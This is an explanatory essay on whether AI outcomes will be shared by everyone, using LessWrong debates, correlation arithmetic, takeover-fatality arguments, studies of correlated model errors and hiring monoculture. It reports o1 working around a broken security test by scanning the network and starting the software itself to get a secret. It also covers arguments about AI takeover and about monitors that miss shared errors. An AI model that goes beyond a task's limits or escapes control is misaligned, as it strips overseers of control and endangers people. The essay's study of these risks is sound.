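# Whether AI will turn out well or badly for everyone together

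## What it means for people's AI outcomes to be correlated

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make people far richer and healthier, take away many of their livelihoods or, as some researchers fear, kill everyone. Forecasts of these outcomes usually give odds for humanity as a whole, so they don't show how closely one person's outcome would match another's. People's AI outcomes are correlated when they tend to be good or bad for different people in the same possible futures. If the correlation is strong, a programmer in Toronto and a nurse in Manila would get rich in the same futures and be ruined in the same futures. If it is weak, one could prosper while the other is ruined. This matters because insurance and public safety nets depend on people who are doing well supporting people who are not, and nobody could provide that support in a disaster that struck everyone.

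### An exchange at New Year 2026

The question came up in roughly these words on LessWrong, a web forum where many members think advanced AI may destroy humanity. Shortly before New Year 2026, a student named Parv published an essay there called *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*. Parv described feeling that no personal effort would measurably lower the risk from AI and that there would be no later chance to try. Other young readers recognized themselves in it, including a 15-year-old who wondered whether to study for exams that might be irrelevant in five years.

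Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team (which tries to make AI systems act as people intend), responded with a post titled *You will be OK*. He advised readers to stop dwelling on what they cannot control. If doom has some probability X that they cannot change, they should focus on the remaining 1−X, much as Americans and Russians got on with their lives under the threat of nuclear war. Readers objected to the title, and on January 1 Barak added an explanation. "OK" was partly a working hypothesis to live by and partly a prediction that the most likely of many possible outcomes was an improvement in life for the vast majority of people, comparable in scale to the gains since pre-industrial times. He did not mean that every reader would be OK.

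One commenter thought this missed the point. A young person, the commenter wrote, cannot rule out a future in which AI automates very little or one in which it automates nearly everything. People with money can spread their investments across these possible futures, for example by putting money into an AI-focused hedge fund, chip and hardware manufacturers, and military technology companies. Most people cannot afford to do this, so they have to guess, and they are unlikely to have a safety net if they guess wrong. Meanwhile, their friends in the industry talk about how to escape the "permanent underclass", a phrase for people whom automation would leave behind for good.

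Barak expected AI outcomes to be "highly correlated" across people, "not necessarily 100%" but close to it, so that either everyone gets lucky or everyone gets very unlucky. He rejected the view that each person's outcome is a separate bet. He added that he had thought this belief was the one thing he shared with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

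The commenter turned out to work at MIRI and did not hold that view, or not in that form. The employee replied that MIRI's staff have to agree on less than outsiders assume. In the complaint, the employee had deliberately set extinction aside to describe people's jobs and money if artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI able to do most of the knowledge work that people do) took 20 years or more to arrive. The employee still worried about extinction, and also about what they called prosaic harms, such as inequality.

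Barak suggested that if AGI took that long, investors would lose patience, funding would shrink, and AI might not change very much in the meantime, for good or ill. The employee meant instead that AI would keep improving quickly but AGI would turn out to be further off than people think, and each new generation of models would disrupt the economy before the gains from the last one had spread. Barak thought voters and investors would insist on seeing benefits sooner than that. Faster growth could also pay for Scandinavian levels of social services in the United States, he said, although he left open whether American politics would deliver them. He conceded that the result would depend more on politics than on economics, and that if AI enabled authoritarian government, there could be very few winners and a vast majority of losers. If democracy held, he was much more optimistic about how widely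 the benefits would spread. The employee expected worse of governments, companies and citizens, and the conversation ended there on friendly terms.

### Two kinds of risk and three futures

Some of the confusion in the exchange comes from treating two kinds of risk as one. Common risk, which economists call aggregate risk, affects everyone at once. Individual risk, which they call idiosyncratic risk, affects some people and not others. A large asteroid is close to a pure common risk, and a house fire is close to a pure individual one. Many economic risks are a mix of the two. A recession makes unemployment more likely for everyone, but most people keep their jobs.

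Another reader complained under *You will be OK* that being reassured by a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at an AI company was like hearing from someone on a hill that all would be fine as a tsunami bore down on the village below. Barak answered that there is no hill when it comes to extinction, and that he was standing on perhaps two inches of sand. He conceded that the job market is different, since a 51-year-old professor is more settled than a student and students face much more uncertainty than they used to. His position therefore gives him a good deal of protection against the individual risk to his career but almost none against the shared risk of extinction.

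AI could lead to roughly three kinds of future. In a shared catastrophe, AI leaves nearly everyone dead or powerless. In broad prosperity, it makes nearly everyone much better off. In a split outcome, it makes some people much better off and others worse off. How strongly people's outcomes correlate depends on how likely each future is and on how gains and losses are distributed in a split outcome.

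Some people rule out a split outcome. One reply to Parv's essay argued that an underclass exists only while its labor has value, and that people make poor workers next to machines. The writer concluded that either everybody dies or everybody gets a trillionaire's resources. If that is right, people's outcomes are perfectly correlated. But the argument depends on somebody choosing to share, because people whose work nobody needs won't become rich otherwise. Barak's remark about authoritarian government concerns the case in which nobody shares.

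### Putting a number on it

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation coefficient, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when learning how one person fared would not change the estimate for another, and 1 when all share the same outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes the formula is short. Let *p* be the chance that any one person does well, and let *P* be the chance that two given people both do well. Then

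ρ = (*P* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²).

If the two people's outcomes were independent, both would do well with probability *p*², so the numerator measures how much more likely joint success is than it would be under independence. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can reach, which occurs when the two always succeed or fail together and *P* equals *p*. Equivalently, ρ is the chance that B does well given that A does well, minus the chance that B does well given that A does badly.

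Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared catastrophe in which everyone does badly, a 60% chance of broad prosperity in which everyone does well, and a 30% chance of a split outcome in which each person independently has a 30% chance of doing well. These odds are invented for illustration, and treating everyone alike in the first two outcomes is a simplification.

One person's chance of doing well is then 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.69. The chance that two people both do well is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.627. If their outcomes were independent, that chance would be 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.476. So the correlation ρ is (0.627 − 0.476) / (0.69 − 0.476), or about 0.71.

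If person A does well, person B also does well about 91% of the time, compared with about 20% if A does badly. The correlation coefficient also gives the share of risk that is common to everyone. About 71% of the variance in one person's outcome is common risk, which comes from not knowing which future will arrive. The other 29% is individual risk, which comes from not knowing whether that person will do well or badly in a future where outcomes are split.

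Changing the futures that go into the sum changes the answer, sometimes by a lot.

| Futures in the calculation | Chance that one person does well | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All three, at 10%, 60% and 30% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| No catastrophe; the other two in the same proportions | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| No catastrophe; a split outcome twice as likely as broad prosperity | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| A split outcome only | 0.30 | 0 |
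| Catastrophe at 92%; the other two in their original proportions | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Barak and the MIRI employee disagree largely because they had different futures in mind. Barak considered all the futures together, where a large common risk raises ρ. The employee left out the catastrophe and described something like a split outcome, where ρ is low or zero. Each could be right about the futures they considered.

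They also disagreed about more than which futures to include. Removing the catastrophe alone only lowers ρ from 0.71 to 0.61, which many people would still call fairly high. To reach 0.44, one also has to think that a split is more likely than broad prosperity if humanity survives. The employee, who expected AI to make governments and companies behave worse, seems to have thought something like this. Barak did not, provided that democracy lasts. On this reading, they mainly disagreed about how likely a split is if there is no catastrophe, and their views about extinction have little to do with it.

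Barak's two pieces of advice are also slightly at odds. *You will be OK* tells people to concentrate on the 1−X of futures in which doom does not happen, and his comment reassures them that outcomes are highly correlated. But part of that correlation comes from the doom. A reader who follows the first piece of advice has already set aside the futures in which everybody fails together, and the remaining futures include all those in which some people do well and others do not.

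The same thing happened more openly in May 2026, when Barak wrote a commencement op-ed for the Harvard student newspaper, *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur* (2026), urging graduates to master AI tools. After he linked to it on LessWrong, a commenter replied sarcastically that a dinosaur might as well have picked a career that insulated it from meteor strikes. Barak noted that the commenter's public profile gave a 92% probability of doom, and suggested reading the op-ed as advice for the other 8%. The commenter answered that about five of those eight percentage points were worlds in which governments soon ban large training runs and monitor AI companies, so career advice for an AI economy applied only to the remaining three. Someone with these beliefs should think people's fates are very highly correlated overall, with ρ at 0.90 under the example's other assumptions. But that figure is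 almost no use to them in choosing a career, because no career helps in the 92% and the choice therefore depends on the few remaining cases, where ρ may be anything.

The coefficient ρ can also be high when very few people win, as in Barak's authoritarian case. If only 1% of people do well in the split outcome, instead of 30%, ρ across all three futures rises from 0.71 to 0.99, because two people picked at random would almost certainly both be losers. A high ρ is therefore compatible with extreme injustice. Barak's concession about authoritarian government is consistent with his claim that outcomes are highly correlated, but not with the more comforting version of that claim, in which nobody gets left behind.

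The example also assumes that luck determines who does well in a split. It might instead depend on ownership, with the 30% of people who hold shares in AI companies doing well and the 70% who live on wages doing badly. For two strangers picked at random, ρ is still 0.71. But people usually know whether they own shares. Between two wage earners, ρ is 1, because they do well or badly together in every future, and between a wage earner and an owner it is about 0.41. A single figure for all of humanity averages over these pairs.

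### Living standards, rank and timing

So far "doing well" has meant being well off in absolute terms: food, health, housing and years of life. Barak's prediction is about these absolute living standards, which can in principle rise or fall for everybody together. But people who talk about a permanent underclass are often concerned with a person's position relative to others.

If one person moves up the income ranking, someone else must move down. Because ranks have a fixed total, the average correlation between two people's ranks in a group of *n* is −1/(*n* − 1), assuming everyone's rank is equally uncertain. That is about −0.001 in a group of a thousand and effectively zero for a whole country. The same holds for shares of national income, which always add up to 100%. For people who care only about rank, AI outcomes are therefore effectively uncorrelated on average in any future with survivors,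 however rich everyone becomes.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, took up the worry about a permanent underclass in *Open Thread 415*, addressing mainly well-off people in Silicon Valley who were spreading it. If AI does not transform the economy, he argued, human labor will not be obsolete, and so there will be no permanent underclass for that reason. If it does, the economy might grow 100-fold, as it did with the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold with the colonization of the solar system. In an economy 100 times larger, a person whose share of total income falls by nine tenths is still ten times richer in absolute terms. But if the share falls to less than a hundredth of what it was, the person is poorer than before, and a person with no share receives nothing however much the economy grows. So for growth to lift everyone, people who own nothing and can no longer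 sell their work must still receive some part of the total, through taxes, gifts or falling prices.

People who are better off in absolute terms may not feel better off, either. Barak himself expected people to disagree, even afterward, about whether AI had been good or bad. He imagined people free of disease and poverty who miss the 2020s, when the young still had the thrill of fending for themselves.

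The other confusion is about timing. Two people's living standards might be closely tied in 2060 but hardly tied at all in 2030. Outcomes seem most likely to diverge during the transition, the years when AI is spreading through the economy but has not yet replaced most human work. Most of what Barak says about this period assumes that they will. He acknowledged that some companies seem to have slowed entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI. He also guessed that workers with 10 to 15 years' experience might be hit harder than beginners, because they are less adaptable and not yet financially secure. In *AI is a Meteor. Don’t be a Dinosaur* he tells graduates that teams of a few young people will soon match what used to take companies of hundreds or thousands, and that he hopes they will be among those people. In a reply to a critic, he says that times of transition favor the young. Such advice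 makes sense only if people's outcomes differ, because if ρ were exactly 1, no choice of skills could make one graduate's outcome better than another's.

The critic, a fellow computer scientist who signed as Huck, did not accept Barak's defense that the op-ed was about economic adaptation rather than physical survival. Huck wrote that for most people earning a living is physical survival, and that many good computer science students were already struggling to find work. Barak's long-run optimism does not really answer that. A person who loses an income in 2027 has to get through the years before the general improvement arrives. One commenter under *You will be OK* claimed, without citing a source, that average wages took up to a century to recover after earlier waves of mechanization. Even a 15-year recovery would take up most of a 55-year-old's remaining working life. What matters to that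 worker is nearly all in the transition, when people's outcomes are only weakly correlated, while a child born in 2026 has more reason to care about the correlation that comes afterward.

The two periods are also connected. The MIRI employee feared that near-term job losses and inequality would wear down society's collective sanity, and with it the ability to avoid extinction later. If so, losses that begin as individual risk, falling on only some people, make it more likely that everyone eventually loses together.

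## How loss of control and shared models could give everyone the same bad outcome

Barak told his readers that if AI caused extinction, no one would be in a safe position. The best-known case for that view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. The book is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. MIRI calls extinction the default outcome unless governments halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Each step of the argument, if it holds, rules out a way some people might fare better than others.

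### Why a takeover might spare no one

The argument begins with what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would want. An AI can "want" something in this sense without having feelings. Yudkowsky's example is Stockfish, a chess program that defends every pawn without emotion because it is good at steering games toward a win. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that companies build the same tenacity into AI when they train it on harder and harder problems. In one security test, OpenAI's 2024 model o1 had to break into a piece of software and steal a secret, but a bug in the test had kept the software from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a way to start the software itself, and had it print the secret. Yudkowsky expects much more capable systems to end up with a jumble of goals that nobody chose. At least one of those goals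 would probably always benefit from a little more energy.

People would then be worth keeping only if they were the best means to one of those goals. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they would not be. A person who helps an AI at chess now makes it play worse. An AI that valued diverse opinions could design AI minds that differed more than people do and used less energy. Another part of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, describes a hypothetical AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into more symmetrical objects. Even an AI that specifically valued human symmetry would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Egg producers treated chickens similarly, breeding faster layers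 and keeping them in miserable conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs.

This reasoning leaves no favored group. An AI that has no use for people has no use for engineers or heads of state either.

Soares's LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI beyond human control wouldn't leave people alone, for two reasons. First, people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, so killing them is an easy precaution. Second, the AI could use the energy they depend on. Plants and animals contain energy, and the sun has vastly more. If the AI surrounds the sun with collectors, Earth freezes even if the AI ignores Earth entirely.

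A remote island offers no protection against that, and money might not either. By Yudkowsky's figures, Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light, so an AI collecting that light would give up only that fraction by letting Earth's share through. Yudkowsky puts Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he won't do it just because he can afford to.

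People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight. Economists often point out that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. This principle, the law of comparative advantage, applies only while both countries exist. It doesn't guarantee that people could make anything with the sunlight that an AI would value more than what it could make itself. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many horses no longer covered the cost of their feed. Rich people would be in much the same position as poor people, because a fortune consists mostly of claims that courts and police enforce, and after a loss of control nobody could make an AI honor them.

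### Survivors, partial disasters and rival AIs

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* doesn't claim certainty. It compares the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. A review in Lawfare objected that the book's thesis remains unproven. Nobody has settled how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The article adds that some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own.

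Those doubts are mostly about whether a takeover will happen. In a comment under Soares's post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered the separate question of whether a takeover would kill everyone. He put the chance that it kills billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight falls within that range, so the two roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people, but they disagree about whether it would do it.

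Christiano thinks an AI might spare humanity, because training produces messy preferences that could easily include some slight concern for the civilization that built it. Slight concern would be enough, since sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on things like treating fictional characters well. Soares replied that an AI that cares a little about something like humans might build an improved imitation of them instead. He thinks getting an AI to care in the right way, even slightly, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

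Even if Christiano is right, an AI that cares slightly about humanity might not care about each person. It could keep a few thousand people alive and let the rest die, which would hardly lower the correlation between people's outcomes. If people survived but had no power, whether after a sudden takeover or a gradual loss of influence, that would still be a shared catastrophe.

Several rival AIs would not necessarily be safer than one. Christiano thinks war between them is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AI systems as a whole would lose almost nothing by delaying industrial growth for a month to keep Earth livable, but an AI fighting an equal may not be able to wait even a few days. If the AIs cooperate instead, people could face something much like a single power. Soares expects less fighting because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

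A war would probably affect people less equally than a darkened sun would. Christiano also thinks that a fairly weak AI might kill many people while taking over, for example by carrying out threats to make governments back down. People far from the targets would have a better chance of surviving.

An AI might also need some people for a while, to run the power plants and chip factories until machines can. AI Impacts, a research group, has examined whether an AI that killed all humans might doom itself. An AI with long-term goals must survive to pursue them, so it has a reason to keep useful workers alive. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survives, but it also has less reason to seize the world's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI needs no human group therefore fits an AI that already controls a working robot economy better than one still trying to build it.

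Researchers disagree about how many people would die in an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects large fractions of humanity to die if misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with people's) take over, but he thinks extinction is unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a "sharply bimodal" result, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a side effect of rapid industrial growth.

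Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change most people's actions much. But the correlation between people's outcomes, ρ, depends heavily on how deaths are distributed across possible futures. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of dying in a takeover, so that the average death toll is half of humanity. If exactly half of humanity is certain to die, and chance decides who, ρ is 0. If either 5% or 95% of people die, with equal probability, ρ is 0.81. If either everyone or nobody dies, with equal probability, ρ is 1.

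### Models that make the same mistakes

AI could also give many people the same bad outcome without any takeover, because they rely on systems with the same flaws. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly share a basic design called the transformer. Companies train them on much of the same internet text and refine them by similar methods. Many products also run on identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. A flaw in the weights affects all of those products at once.

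*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mistakes of more than 350 models overlap, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It compared each pair of models on the questions both got wrong, because two good models will often agree just by being right. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

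Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A second leading model may therefore be a less independent check on the first than it seems.

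The same is true when one AI checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially large for models from the same company. This also makes AI harder to control, because a monitor prone to the same mistakes as the system it watches will tend to miss important failures.

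Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all fairly old models by then, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of an event, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of the three companies' models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, with a range of 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Based on earlier research, Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for correlations between human forecasters' errors.

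Correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors correlate at ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a single model were equivalent to about 1.4. A market in which the copies traded was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy on its own, which was right 70.2% of the time.

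But a correlation of 0.77 doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because surprising events make even sensible forecasters' errors correlate. If three such forecasters all give an event a 10% chance and it happens, each has an error of −0.9.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (February 2026) that such figures mean little without a baseline for how often independent models would agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If each has an independent 70% chance on every question, both will be right or both wrong 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But if 70% of the questions are very easy and 30% are nearly impossible, the two will succeed and fail together almost every time, even if they share nothing except a level of ability.

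Jo and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on Kim's study, reanalyzed the data from both leaderboards with a baseline that accounted for difficulty. On HELM, the correlations became much smaller, and some turned slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, some correlation remained, and the models clustered by developer.

The new baseline has its own weakness, because the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the baseline treated any question they all missed as hard, so the correlation disappeared, even though these models probably have a lot in common. It came back as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. They concluded that the Hugging Face data shows some shared flaws, but that the HELM data cannot show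 whether its models share flaws.

If every model gives the same bad medical advice, patients suffer together, and it may not matter much to them whether the cause is shared training or a hard question. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because switching to a differently trained model can help with a shared flaw but not with a question that no model can answer.

A shared error also has to influence people before it can harm them. Spiro looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had moved toward the models' predictions after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and found no clear effect after accounting for everyone's forecasts moving toward the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The site's forecasters were also far more accurate than these models and had little reason to defer to them, but less expert users might defer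 more.

### Four labs with a 10% risk each

Despite these risks, it could be more dangerous for AI companies to use different methods. Suppose that four labs each have a 10% chance of building an AI that kills everyone. If they use the same method, and it is either safe for all of them or unsafe for all of them, the total risk is 10%. If their methods have nothing in common, humanity survives only if all four are safe. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the total risk is about 34%. By this argument, a lab that tries something unusual may add more danger than a more advanced lab that does what everyone else does.

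But the argument assumes that one unsafe AI is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a safe AI could reliably stop an unsafe one, all four labs would have to fail, and differences between them would be a great advantage.

| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Risk if labs are fully correlated | Risk if labs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe lab | 10% | 34% |
| Four unsafe labs | 10% | 0.01% |

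Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligence belongs in the top row. Someone who expects defenders to keep up with attackers will favor the bottom row. The sums also use a fixed 10% risk for each lab, although a shared method could change that risk. Safety researchers could all study the same kind of system, which should help them find its faults. But if they found one they couldn't fix, there might be no other well-developed method to turn to.

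In both rows, a catastrophe kills everyone, so similarity between labs changes its probability but not how evenly the harm is spread. With smaller failures, similarity can change how evenly harm is spread without changing each person's risk. Suppose each lab serves a quarter of humanity and a failure harms only that lab's customers. Each person then has a 10% chance of harm, whether the labs fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the outcomes of two people who use different labs are uncorrelated, but if they fail together, ρ is 1 and there is a 10% chance that everyone is harmed at once.

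### When every employer uses the same model

In hiring, a shared model can instead give one person the same bad outcome at every firm. Kyle Behm was rejected from job after job. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells his story from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on the harm that algorithms do.

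In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how often different systems reject the same people, a pattern they called outcome homogenization. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), their results supported the idea that this happens more often when systems are built from shared components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* also cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. So firms could in principle use models that make different decisions without losing accuracy, but developers often don't get this variety unless they try to.

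If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job, and each firm ranks applicants independently and at random, about 99% of applicants get between one and ten interviews and only 0.3% get none. If the firms all use the same model, a quarter of applicants get 20 interviews and everyone else gets none. The average is five in both cases, but sharing a model makes each person's results perfectly correlated across firms and makes the differences between people as large as possible.

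Using different models brings back only some of the variety. Kim and colleagues ran this experiment with real résumés and job descriptions, with each firm using one of 20 language models chosen at random. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, although some of them may have been poor candidates for any of the jobs.

Hedden and Raghavan argue, however, that critics have overlooked the difference between getting an interview and getting a job. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whichever algorithms the firms use. Even with a shared algorithm, rejection by one firm needn't mean rejection by the rest, because the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top remaining candidate at the next. Sharing an algorithm changes who is left out but doesn't by itself change how many. Before anyone knows how the algorithms will rank the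 candidates, the correlation between any two candidates' job outcomes is also the same whether the firms use shared or separate algorithms, at −1/99, or almost zero.

In an earlier mathematical model, from Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), a shared algorithm gives many applicants a better chance of getting their favorite job but also a higher risk of having no job at all. Someone who can't afford to be unemployed might therefore prefer firms to use different algorithms, while someone with savings might not. Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this, since applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model. Applying to more jobs also helped less under a shared model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work, compared with about seven times as likely when firms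 chose at random.

This reassurance depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Lenders, by contrast, can often approve anyone whose score is high enough, so if they all adopt the same score, more people could end up unable to borrow from anyone. Bias can matter even when the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because every decision comes from the same ranking. But if nobody corrects the discrimination and the algorithm ranks every member of some group at the bottom, they could all be out of work, while other people hold the jobs that some of them would otherwise have had.

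## How growth and falling prices could give everyone the same good outcome

If its gains spread widely enough, AI could make nearly everyone prosperous, including people who own no part of an AI company. It could make the things they buy cheaper and lead to medicines and other discoveries that anyone can use. It could also make the economy so large that a tiny share of it, passed on through taxes or gifts, would be enough for them to live on comfortably.

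### Who gets the value of an invention

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the savings only until its rivals copy it. Competition then pushes the price down toward the new cost, and buyers get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that the profits American firms made from their innovations were a tiny fraction of what those innovations were worth to society. The alchemist in the title learns to make gold and expects to sell it at the old price, forgetting that the new supply will lower the price. In a 2004 version of the work, Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept around 3% of the value created by the major advances of the late twentieth century.

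Consumers seem to be getting most of the value of chatbots, too. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. The companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14 billion in 2025, so even if all of it had been profit, users would have received roughly nine tenths of the total value. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, reported in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), gave a similar split for 2024, with $97 billion for American users and $7 billion in American revenue. The newest figure from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What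 is generative AI worth?* is $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

These are answers to a hypothetical question, and they varied widely. The median user would have given up the tools for about $11, less than a tenth of the mean, and 44% of adults under 65 didn't use them at all. Most of the benefit therefore went to a minority of keen users. However, how much people valued the tools was only weakly related to their income, and the researchers could detect no relationship with having a college degree. The survey also leaves out harms, so a copywriter who has lost clients to ChatGPT but would want $50 to stop using it still adds $50 to the total.

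Falling prices help only the people who buy those goods. According to *Inflation Inequality* (Jaravel, 2020), prices for the poorest fifth of American households rose 2.20% a year between 2004 and 2015, compared with 1.86% for the richest fifth, a gap of nearly 4% over 11 years. Jaravel traces much of the gap to innovation. Companies develop new products where sales are growing, and as the incomes of the rich grew faster than everyone else's, sales grew fastest for expensive products. More of these products then competed with each other, which slowed their price increases. For retail goods alone, *The unequal gains from product innovations* found a gap of 0.66 percentage points a year, or 0.88 after counting the benefit of new products. If the income from AI goes mostly to people who are already rich, companies may use AI mostly to invent things for them.

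Discoveries can spread more evenly, because one person using a discovery doesn't leave less of it for others. Once someone finds a molecule that cures a disease, factories in many countries can make it, usually at a low price after the patent expires. Rich and poor patients with the same cancer would need the same pill. Barak writes in *You will be OK* that he wouldn't be surprised if AI helped cure cancer before San Francisco significantly cut its red tape for building. Such a cure would be close to a gain for everyone, though not for people who died before it reached their hospital.

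### How $25,000 could become $2.5 million

Scott Alexander is at least as confident as Barak that people will mostly win or lose together. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes the outcome in which a few oligarchs capture everything as a "tiny shoreline" between a "vast ocean" of annihilation and a "vast continent" of plenty. He tells his readers that they would be fine even in that outcome, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst they could expect is a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

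Alexander sets out the arithmetic in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold and the stock market grows with it, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. An owner who drew 4% of that each year would have $100,000 to spend. Someone with no savings would need a transfer, but redistributing 1% of the economy could give everyone today's average income, because 1% of an economy 100 times larger equals everything produced today. If the economy grew a million-fold, 0.0001% would be enough. By Alexander's figures, Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

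The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the $25,000 grows as fast as the economy. Suppose 100-fold growth takes 30 years, which requires about 17% a year. A fund that returned 10% a year would turn $25,000 into about $436,000, which is still a lot of money but far short of $2.5 million. Nordhaus's findings suggest one reason a fund might lag behind the economy. When competition passes more of AI's value on to consumers, less is left for shareholders.

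The saver also has to keep the money invested. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, perhaps for longer than they can stay solvent, so he thinks savings are worth having. But a person who loses a job and spends the $25,000 on rent has no shares left when the growth comes. For people who keep their shares, those shares are worth $2.5 million only if whoever is in power by then still respects ordinary people's property.

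Somebody must also choose to give the money to people without savings. Alexander expects this to happen, because the amount needed is so small and many people getting rich from AI have shown an interest in charity. The world's record on extreme poverty is less encouraging, since it persists even though nearly ending it would cost a small share of global output. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to estimate the cost of cutting extreme poverty to 1% of the population with direct payments. Aid programs can't tell exactly who is poor, which makes this several times more expensive. Even with that included, the worldwide cost is about 0.3% of global output, which Stanford's business school puts at roughly $318 billion a year.

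So the world could nearly end extreme poverty for less than a third of the 1% in Alexander's calculation, but it hasn't. His American figures don't show that it would, because governments spend most of what they redistribute on their own residents, and people abroad can't vote on that spending. But giving becomes easier as donors get richer. In an economy 100 times larger, the same $318 billion would be 0.003% of output, and a handful of generous people might cover it.

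### How long British workers waited

The rise in living standards since pre-industrial times, which Barak uses as a yardstick for AI, eventually reached most people in the countries that industrialized first. Economic historians disagree about how long it took to reach British workers.

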